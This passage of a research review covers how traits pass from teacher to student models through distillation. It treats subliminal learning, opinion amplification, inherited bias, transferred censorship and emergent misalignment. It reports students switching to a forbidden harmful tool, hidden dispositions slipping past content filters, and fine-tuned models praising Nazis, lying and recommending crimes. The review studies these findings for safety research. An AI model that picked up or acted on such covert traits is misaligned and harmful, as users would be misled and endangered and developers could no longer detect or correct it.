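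The difference also appeared in some actions. In a test where the proper tool kept failing, students of the harm-accepting teacher switched more often to a forbidden tool with an openly harmful name. The results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless name.

The effect was weaker with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. Ministral-8B students still followed the expected order, but with smaller differences. Qwen2.5-7B followed it only in part, and the three Granite students hardly differed. The Mistral teachers' own harm avoidance was 21% and 48%, almost as wide a gap as between the Qwen teachers, so a smaller difference between teachers probably doesn't explain the weaker transfer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

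### Masking, rewriting and retraining

About 2% of the tokens in the science answers were divergence tokens, mostly ordinary words such as "spread" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. A list of suspicious words would not have found them, because the same word was a divergence token in some sentences and not in others. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the other teacher's.

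Tang and Yen retrained the students with these positions left out of the loss. The gap in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, a reduction of 29%, and from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite, a reduction of 59%. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not have this effect. Accuracy on science questions did not change significantly.

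Rewriting the answers did not remove the gap either. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase the teachers' answers before any distillation, and again kept only questions whose rewritten answers were all correct. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, about two thirds of the words sampled from the original divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

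The rewriters also had their own effects. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the original teacher's answers lowered its harm avoidance by 14.5 points when Ministral had rewritten them and raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had. A developer who adds a rewriting step to remove one model's influence may therefore introduce another's.

Finally, Tang and Yen tried to repair students after distillation. Fine-tuning on safe answers cut harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% and made the students comply with more harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, raised harm avoidance for the harm-accepting teacher's students from 31% to 39% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28% to 66% for Granite. It also raised harm avoidance for the original teacher's students, so the gap between the two groups shrank but remained. It fell from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B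 and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite.

### Traits in a teacher's scores

A teacher can pass on a disposition without writing any text. In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students wrote their own answers and the Qwen3-32B teachers only scored the tokens. Harm avoidance still differed by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite, depending on the teacher. Filtering the training text wouldn't help here, since the student wrote it.

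Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, similarly found that an LLM judge's preference passed to a student when the judge's scores determined which of the student's answers became more probable. Kim and Choi did not detect this effect when they built the judge on another model. This need not conflict with Tang and Yen's result, because their teachers scored each token and so gave the student far more information than a judge that scores whole answers.

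### Political and religious leanings

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, looked at opinions. Their main experiments vary the mix of opinions in the training text, but one asks whether a lean can pass through text that contains no opinions. They trained copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on American survey questions so that each copy's answers matched those of one of two groups, defined by political party, education or religion. These copies then served as teachers and answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets:

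- WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word refers to
- MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions
- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems

Three smaller models from different families trained on these answers and then took the opinion survey. If a student's answers match group 1 on $n_1$ questions and group 2 on $n_2$, its agreement score is

$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

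A score of 0.5 means no lean. The researchers took the score of the student whose teacher leaned towards group 1 and subtracted the score of the student whose teacher leaned towards group 2. The difference was positive for every dataset, attribute and student model, so the leanings had passed from teacher to student. It was largest for religion and smallest when the student was Qwen3-1.7B.

The format of the answers doesn't explain this result. The opinion training and WinoGrande both used numbered options, but the leanings also passed through MMLU's lettered options and GSM8K's written solutions. They extended to survey questions that the teachers had not been trained on. However, the experiment compared teachers with opposite leanings, which makes a difference easier to find than it would be with a single, mildly leaning teacher.

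Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues had earlier used normal-looking text to pass positive sentiment about Ronald Reagan, Stalin and Catholicism from one model family to another (*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, 2025). According to Gisler and colleagues, though, the filtered text still contained associations with these subjects, so a more careful reader might have found them. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer in models that process images as well as text. Preferences for animals and faces passed through numbers from an unrelated visual task, although the strength of the transfer varied with the preference and the model.

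### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues controlled the meaning of the text more tightly. They used Claude to write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, for example about how microscopes magnify objects. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher then paraphrased each sentence several times under a system prompt about loving a particular animal. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that an LLM judge scored 0.95 or less for faithfulness, and used a keyword filter to remove references to the animal. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases, and a control copy on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt.

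| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase over the control (points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

Only two of the five preferences passed strongly. For those two, Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies, which the teachers also had to paraphrase faithfully. The dolphin preference still rose by 18.1 points and the eagle preference by 12.8. A second judge found softened or reversed insults in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases, too few to be a likely explanation for the increases.

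This matters for rephrased pretraining text, since even a faithful paraphrase can pass on the rewriter's preferences. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The teacher and student were the same model, the researchers fine-tuned the student rather than pretraining it, and no person checked the paraphrases for faithfulness.

### The sceptics' case

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on particular training settings and is too unstable to pass on behaviour reliably. They repeated the number experiments with different LoRA ranks. The rank is the shorter side of the thin matrices that LoRA trains, and a higher rank gives the student more parameters to adjust. Preferences transferred most strongly at a middle rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and more weakly at lower and higher ranks. When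 the researchers fine-tuned all the model's parameters, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student fine-tuned with its default system prompt named wolves in up to 50% of answers when the test used the same prompt. When the test used no system prompt, it named them in at most 13%, compared with 9% for the original model. Nief and colleagues also applied LoRA's changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. This suggests the student learned to name the animal in a familiar context rather than to prefer it everywhere. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers often use the same system prompt in training and in the finished product.

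Replications on other models have had mixed results. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B acquired many preferences, Gemma 3 fewer, and Ministral-8B almost none. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than those for animals. Preferences also passed less well through chess moves than through numbers, perhaps partly because the filter let illegal moves through.

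*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found a similar spread when it tested whether a habit of picking a certain letter in multiple-choice questions would pass. The habit passed in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from under 0.2 points to about 10. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect "very brittle" and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training process will pass on.

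Some apparent transfer may also be noise. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that traits often rise and fall during fine-tuning, and that training on data from a teacher without a preference can shift them too. Researchers who test a student only once, without a control, could mistake such a shift for transfer. This does not undermine the results of Gisler, van der Weijden and their colleagues, who compared students with controls trained on a neutral model's output.

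Sceptics can also object that the teachers in these experiments are unlike ordinary ones. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most studies create the trait with a system prompt or a steering vector instead of fine-tuning. It adds that Blank and colleagues found weaker traits in students of fine-tuned teachers. A typical prompt states that the model thinks about owls all the time, and no commercial teacher has a preference like that. Tang and Yen, and Liu and colleagues, used fine-tuned teachers, but deliberately trained them towards opposite dispositions. These experiments show that a trait can pass to a student, but they don't measure how much an ordinary teacher passes on by accident.

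Tang and Yen's rewriting test is the closest to ordinary use, because nobody had given the rewriters a special disposition. Changing the rewriter from Ministral to Granite still shifted a student's harm avoidance by 33 points. Part of that shift could come from differences in the answers' style or detail, so it doesn't prove that the rewriters' values passed to the student, but it does make it hard to argue that only extreme teachers affect their students.

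### The dispute over LoRA

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) responds to the claim that LoRA causes the effect. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank, but lower ranks need larger steps. When Feng chose the best learning rate for each rank, the preference also passed at low ranks. With 10,000 examples, it still did not pass at the highest ranks or when all the parameters were trained.

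Higher LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 250,000 examples, preferences passed at every LoRA rank. With full fine-tuning, they approached the same strength as the data grew towards a million examples. The added examples had to be new ones, as training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training twice on 25,800. Feng suggests that varied data helps because each new divergence token narrows down which trait the teacher has, though this does not explain why low ranks need so much less data.

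Feng's measurements largely agree with those of Nief and colleagues at 10,000 examples, but they contradict the broader conclusion that full fine-tuning prevents transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in the small model Pythia-160M. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it. Full fine-tuning may give developers some protection when the dataset is small, but the much larger datasets common in distillation may remove it.

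The same experiments contradict a narrower claim by Blank and colleagues that the effect needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Blank and colleagues had found no transfer with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo got transfer with the same method by using a much higher learning rate.

### Whether the models must be related

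Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested whether teacher and student need a shared origin. They used small research models whose pretraining is public, including versions of Pythia that differ in starting parameters, the order of pretraining data, or both. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students on those numbers in many runs with different settings. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

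| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The result in every row is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require teacher and student to have the same starting parameters, though in Pythia sharing them makes the effect much larger. These results fit the theorem, which gives one condition under which transfer should occur and doesn't rule out others. They conflict with the stronger reading of Cloud and colleagues' failed transfers, which is that different starting parameters prevent the effect.

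Most of the cross-model gains are too small to notice in ordinary answers. The largest gains in Pythia often came after training so long that it also harmed the student's general language ability. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the probabilities of animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer in a related test, so part of the signal was in the animal names' own probabilities and not well hidden.

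The studies also differ on whether the order of the numbers matters. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies largely removed the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggested that the signal lay in the sequence. Tang, Anand and Paulo generated numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each one appeared. These preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The results can both be right, most likely because different models encode a preference differently.

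They also repeated the experiments with versions of each model saved during pretraining. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one developed separately, and some versions were good teachers but poor students. So a developer who finds that a trait doesn't pass between two copies of a model can't assume that it won't pass to a different model. The students still acquired the preferences in later training, so these experiments don't show how much passes when a teacher's text is part of the pretraining data.

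A model that resists transfer in one test can still be susceptible in another. Ministral-8B acquired almost no preferences when it trained on numbers or chess moves generated by a copy of itself, but its harm avoidance shifted when it trained on science answers from Qwen teachers. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different traits, teachers and kinds of text.

The steering-vector explanation fits the weak transfer of values through numbers between unrelated models, because a vector's side effects on numbers differ from one model to another. Blank and colleagues found, for example, that OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Values may pass more easily through written answers because different models share more word associations. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned behaviour passed most strongly through harmless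 answers written by a model from the teacher's own family, but a substantial amount also passed through answers from other models. That would make sense if part of the signal were specific to a model family and part were shared.

### Finding the responsible examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples cause a behaviour without judging what they say, so it might find a trait that a content filter misses. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on number lists. Their best method used influence functions. For a training example $z$ and a test answer $q$, such as "dog" as a favourite animal, the score is

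$$\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(q).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the loss on that text changes with the model's parameters, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to each direction of change. A high score means training on the example should make the answer more probable. Calculating $H$ exactly would take far too much computation for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC.

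The scores worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. The 30% of examples with the highest scores had as much effect as the full dataset, and removing high-scoring examples brought the preference below that of the original model. For elephants in the same model, the scores separated harmful from harmless examples much less clearly. When the researchers ranked whole examples in OLMo-3-7B, hardly any method worked except on dogs.

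Scoring single tokens was more reliable, probably because a few important tokens are scattered across many examples. With token scores, EK-FAC found a useful signal for every model and animal. Masking divergence tokens usually worked even better, but the researchers needed other teachers with different preferences to find those tokens. Someone who receives text from an outside company would rarely have those teachers. Influence functions have a similar limitation because the developer must already suspect a particular trait to choose a test answer.

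Another approach limits what the student can learn instead of filtering its data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* describes liminal training, which adds a penalty to the loss when the student's predictions move away from those of the original model. The penalty is strongest early in training and then fades. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it reduced hidden transfer more consistently than paraphrasing did and preserved much of the improvement on the task. A developer can use liminal training without knowing which trait to look for. The method resembles the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect known facts.

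Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. This would have exposed Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher if the developer had used a test like ManagerBench and not only tests of refusal. But a teacher's score doesn't determine how much of a trait it passes on. Liu and colleagues chose teachers with similar agreement scores and still found that the amount of transfer depended on how they had trained each one. Tang, Anand and Paulo moved statements of a preference from the end of a teacher's training documents to the start. This hardly changed the teacher's preference but substantially reduced how much of it the students acquired. A developer would therefore need to test the student as well, and for more traits than the teacher visibly has.

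## Whether opinions are copied in proportion or exaggerated

A developer who balances the opinions in a training set relies on the student model to reproduce that balance. If it does, a set in which 60% of the examples favour closing city centres to cars produces a student that favours closure about 60% of the time, and adding some examples on the other side will correct the imbalance. But if the student exaggerates the majority opinion, the same set could make it favour closure almost every time, so a mild slant in the teacher would become a strong one in the student.

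### Eleven mixtures of survey answers

Liu and colleagues trained the teachers that passed on their leanings through common-sense and maths questions as part of a larger experiment, in which they varied the mix of opinions in the training data. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and kept those on which two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. Of these, 200 questions divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 divide college graduates from people with at most a high-school education, and 104 divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They trained on half of the questions in each set, with 25 rewordings of each question, and tested on the other half.

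Each training example paired a question with the majority answer of one group. The researchers made eleven versions of the data, in which the share of examples with group 1's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) in five ways:

- fine-tuning only
- fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), with one group's answer treated as the better one
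- fine-tuning, then group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question eight times and training favours the answers with above-average rewards, here those that match an opinion drawn from the mixture
- fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO

Only the last stage used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used balanced data.

The agreement score is again the share of answers matching group 1 among those that match either group. If $p$ is the share of training examples with group 1's answer and $\text{Agr}(p)$ is the agreement score after training, the amplification score is

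$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5, \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the data has group 1's answers and the trained model agrees with group 1 on 90% of the questions. Amplification is the difference, 0.2. The maximum in this case is 0.3, because agreement cannot exceed 1. A model that agreed with group 1 on 70% of the questions would score zero, and one that agreed less often would have a negative score.

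In one run, fine-tuning Llama on data in which 60% of the answers were Democratic gave an agreement score of 0.72 with Democrats. In another, DPO on data in which 70% of the answers were from college graduates gave a score of 0.97 with graduates. The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures that contained both opinions. The highest possible average is 25 points.

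| Training | Questions covered in training | Range across models and groups | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| Then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| Then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the majority opinion in every case but one. The training method affected the amount of exaggeration more than the model or the topic did. Models trained with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated least, but this may be partly because the GRPO stage had little effect. GRPO learns from differences between a model's eight answers to the same question, and after DPO a model tends to give the same answer every time, which leaves little to reinforce.

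### Choosing the likeliest answer

A student's answers can exaggerate a mixture even if its probabilities match the data. If a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 70% and always picks the more likely one, it will give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues recorded the model's most likely answer in this way. If they assigned the 60% mixture to the rewordings at random, a model that learned the most common answer to each question would agree with group 1 on about 85% of the questions. Llama's score of 0.72 is below that, so picking the most likely answer could account for all of the exaggeration in that run.

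The researchers tested this explanation with a second score that uses the model's probabilities for all the options. It measures how far these probabilities are from each group's real survey answers to find which group is closer. Amplification fell for all five training methods, most for fine-tuning alone, but did not disappear. They conclude that choosing the likeliest answer is not the cause.

However, the second score can show amplification where there is none. The training data contained only majority answers, while the score compares the model with everyone's answers, and Democrats and Republicans often answered similarly. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, and 70% of the training examples support it. A model that copies the data exactly will give support a probability of 70%. This is further from the Republicans' 45% than the Democrats' 55% is, so the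 second score is 1.0, meaning complete agreement with Democrats, instead of 0.7.

The models' confidence is more informative. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. After fine-tuning on a balanced mixture, confidence was below 0.25, so the models had kept much of the disagreement in their probabilities. A developer could recover some of it by sampling answers according to these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. When training included DPO, confidence ranged from about 0.7 to over 0.9, so the models strongly favored one option on most questions even though the data was evenly split.

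A model can have strong opinions and still have an agreement score near 0.5. If it always gives the Democratic answer to half of the questions and the Republican answer to the other half, it scores 0.5, but a user who asks only one of those questions will get a one-sided answer.

### New questions, reasoning and diluted data

The leanings also spread to questions outside the training data, but more weakly. Agreement followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and then levelled off, so even completely one-sided data did not make the models completely one-sided on new questions. Averaged over all eleven mixtures, the models trained on party opinions were 19 to 26 points away from an even split on new questions, so the negative scores in the table do not mean that they had no lean.

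Balancing the data worked well on the questions it covered. After fine-tuning on an even mixture, the models' agreement scores on those questions were between 0.42 and 0.54. On new questions they ranged from 0.36 to 0.64, so a model can still lean to one side on topics its developer did not balance.

Having the students reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration. GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning in support of each training answer, and the students learned to write such reasoning before choosing an option. Their agreement scores then stayed close to the mix of answers in the training data. They still learned the leaning in the data, so a set with 80% Republican answers produced a largely Republican student.

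Mixing the 2,500 party examples with up to 12,500 general-knowledge questions reduced amplification slightly, but adding more than one general question per opinion brought no consistent further improvement. That makes sense if the student learns from the balance of answers on each subject, since adding chemistry questions doesn't change the balance of answers on gun control. Amplification also appeared in models that had already learned to follow instructions, and under full fine-tuning, where it was somewhat stronger than with LoRA.

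A more serious problem is that the models may have learned which option numbers to choose instead of learning opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the effect mostly reversed too, so that more Democratic training data produced fewer Democratic answers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially after DPO or GRPO. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to the order, so the problem is not unique to this experiment. But it leaves unclear how a student would express the same leaning in an essay, and it weakens the evidence that leanings pass through task answers if those students took the survey with numbered options in the usual order.

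The opinions in these experiments also came from people. GPT models wrote the rewordings and the reasoning, but each answer was the majority choice of a group in a human survey. Model-written opinions usually come as paragraphs with reasons and qualifications, which might reduce exaggeration as the reasoning did. But some exaggeration may happen before the student sees the text. If a teacher gives one side a probability of 60% and always writes its most likely answer, every document will take that side and the student will have no mix of opinions to copy. Asking the teacher how divided it is would not reveal this, so a developer would have to measure the mix in the teacher's text.

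### Removing a leaning

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo leanings that a model had already learned. They started with eleven versions of Llama, fine-tuned on the party mixtures, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version further on each of the eleven mixtures to see which mixture would bring its agreement back to 0.5.

A second round of fine-tuning corrected the political leaning of every version, however strong, with roughly balanced data (between 40% and 60% Democratic answers). With DPO, balanced data changed the models little, and correcting the most partisan ones took a clear majority of opposing answers.

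In some models, GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture. If a model gives the Republican answer all eight times, GRPO has no Democratic answer to reinforce. When fine-tuning was followed by either DPO or GRPO, at most two of the eleven versions of each base model failed to reach balance. When DPO came before GRPO, four versions of Llama, five of Qwen and eight of OLMo failed. When GRPO came first, three versions of Llama, seven of Qwen and none of OLMo failed.

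Fine-tuning strongly exaggerates a new mixture of opinions but is easy to reverse, while DPO followed by GRPO exaggerates the mixture little but preserves an old leaning. A developer who inherits a partisan model would probably do best to fine-tune it on balanced answers and check the result on other questions.

Even then, the old leaning may not be entirely gone. The researchers halved the parameter changes from the last stage of training. In models that had gone from Republican to Democratic in two stages, 59% of the Democratic answers switched back to Republican ones, compared with only 1% in models that had been Democratic throughout. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore respond very differently to later changes, and a developer can't predict the difference from the score alone.

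### Bias inherited from generated biographies

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied "bias inheritance", their term for the passing on of social bias through model-written text. They had their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write short biographies and answers to questions about cultural values, then fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of this text and human data. Model-written text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the mixture.

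They used six kinds of request to bring out different biases. For biographies, the requests were of the following kinds:

| How the request identifies people | One person | Two people compared |
|---|---|---|
| One stated trait | A female professor | A woman and a man in the same workplace |
| Several stated traits | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | Two colleagues of different ages, genders and cultures |
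| Name only | A person called João | Two colleagues identified by name |

When a request described two people, the model had to write about the "outstanding one". A seventh, neutral request mentioned only a profession.

The researchers tested the students on ten tasks. Three concerned gender: identifying a person's profession from a biography, choosing whom to hire and recommending a salary. The other seven concerned culture: detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam, vulgar language, social bias and abuse, and writing stories about characters with Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish names.

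For Llama, synthetic biographies generally widened the gap between men and women. The model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men. On cultural tasks, a synthetic share of 10% or 20% generally improved the detection of hate speech, spam and offensive language, while detection of social bias and abuse got worse as the share increased. In the stories, negative adjectives became less common for characters with Spanish names, but more common for those with Arabic names when the share was 20% or 50%.

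These results don't follow the proportions in the text in any simple way. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions when given the neutral request. Training on these biographies still lowered its accuracy on women's biographies, though from the counts alone one would expect the opposite, if anything.

The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 human-written biographies with synthetic ones and trained GPT-4o-mini on the result, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose women more often for jobs. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also shifted towards women, while four Qwen3 models shifted towards men. The larger Qwen models generally had wider salary gaps. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training may explain its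 shift, but did not test this.

The design makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from bias. Raising the synthetic share also changed the style and variety of the training text, and the researchers had no unbiased synthetic biographies for comparison. Some model-written text reduces bias. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary text from an unmodified teacher usually made students less stereotyped. It reports an increase when a misaligned teacher was prompted for bias, with a stronger effect when teacher and student belonged to the same model family.

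Li and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added a warning before each synthetic text, saying that the text might contain bias. This helped most with simple tasks, such as identifying professions, and less with hiring decisions or cultural values. The second replaced names, gendered words and cultural labels with neutral terms or blanks. It worked best when the share of synthetic data was low, probably because it could not remove biases that the text expressed in other ways. The third added a penalty to the training loss when the model's average internal representation of the synthetic text differed from that of the human text. It worked best on hiring and salaries, but less well on some biases when half the data was synthetic.

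All three remedies did poorly on survey answers that the model had written in the role of a person from a stated culture. These examples used the same questions as the human data and differed only in their answers, so masking had little to remove.

### Censorship in models distilled from DeepSeek

Researchers have also measured copying in released models, outside these constructed datasets. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, often refuses questions about Chinese politics or answers them with official positions. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three models from American companies did not treat as harmful. They put these questions to six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 using about 800,000 examples. The smaller models censored only 0.15% to 0.30%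 of the questions.

The distilled models had therefore inherited R1's reasoning ability with almost none of its censorship. Most of the few censored answers concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the researchers think the distillation data may have included some censored examples. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a model it calls DeepSeek-R1-70B, which judging by its size is probably the largest of the six, refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. That study searched for topics the model would refuse, so finding some remaining censorship is consistent with the low rate that Naseh and colleagues measured.

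A test of a newer DeepSeek model had a similar result. In July 2026, the American company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on financial problems. It then compared answers to 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one about another country, for example one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The company's founder, cgorlla, reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that DeepSeek's scores on the two kinds of question differed by 45 points out of 100 on the core political pairs. Every student model stayed within one point of the model it started from.

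Transfer was unlikely in this case because the training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese topics and the teacher and student came from different model families. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* notes that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to pass. The result is useful to a company that distils a Chinese model for a narrow task, but it does not show what would happen if the student were trained on DeepSeek's answers about history or politics.

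Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. With 30 censored answers in the training data, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With only ten, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese topics, while scores on maths and science tests barely fell.

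The 30 censored answers were less than 3% of the training examples, yet the student censored its answers to over 95% of the questions about Taiwan. A developer who looked only at their share of the dataset would have badly underestimated the effect. All the added answers about Taiwan were censored, so the student had few if any open answers on that subject to learn from.

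## Whether learning falsehoods changes a model's moral conduct

Some training data changes a model's behaviour much more widely than the censored answers about Taiwan did. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on a wider set of 48.

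The effect depended on the apparent reason for the bad code. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security, training on the same answers hardly changed the model's conduct elsewhere. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on this classroom data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class.

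Giving someone insecure code without a warning is harmful in itself, but most errors in synthetic data are only incorrect. Researchers have therefore tested whether training on false answers also makes a model behave badly.

### Wrong advice in eight fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

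The researchers tested the copies on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, from "hey I feel bored" to a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples and read high-scoring answers from each model before calling that model misaligned.

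Models became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct sets. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

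These answers came from a model that had been told to be wrong, so their wording might have passed on a malicious disposition, as in subliminal learning. Wang and colleagues addressed this by training OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. This also caused misalignment in many of the fields tested. The grader gave the model only a number, so a teacher's wording cannot explain the result. Some of the trained models referred to themselves in their written reasoning as a different character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

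### Personas inside the model

To find out what had changed, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased most after training on wrong answers, then added each one to the original GPT-4o's activity to see whether it caused misalignment. Ten had a particularly strong effect, and subtracting them from the misaligned models' activity made those models behave better.

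The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

One possible explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on wrong answers about cars would then strengthen a character who gives bad advice, because this lowers the loss, and the same character also recommends robbing banks.

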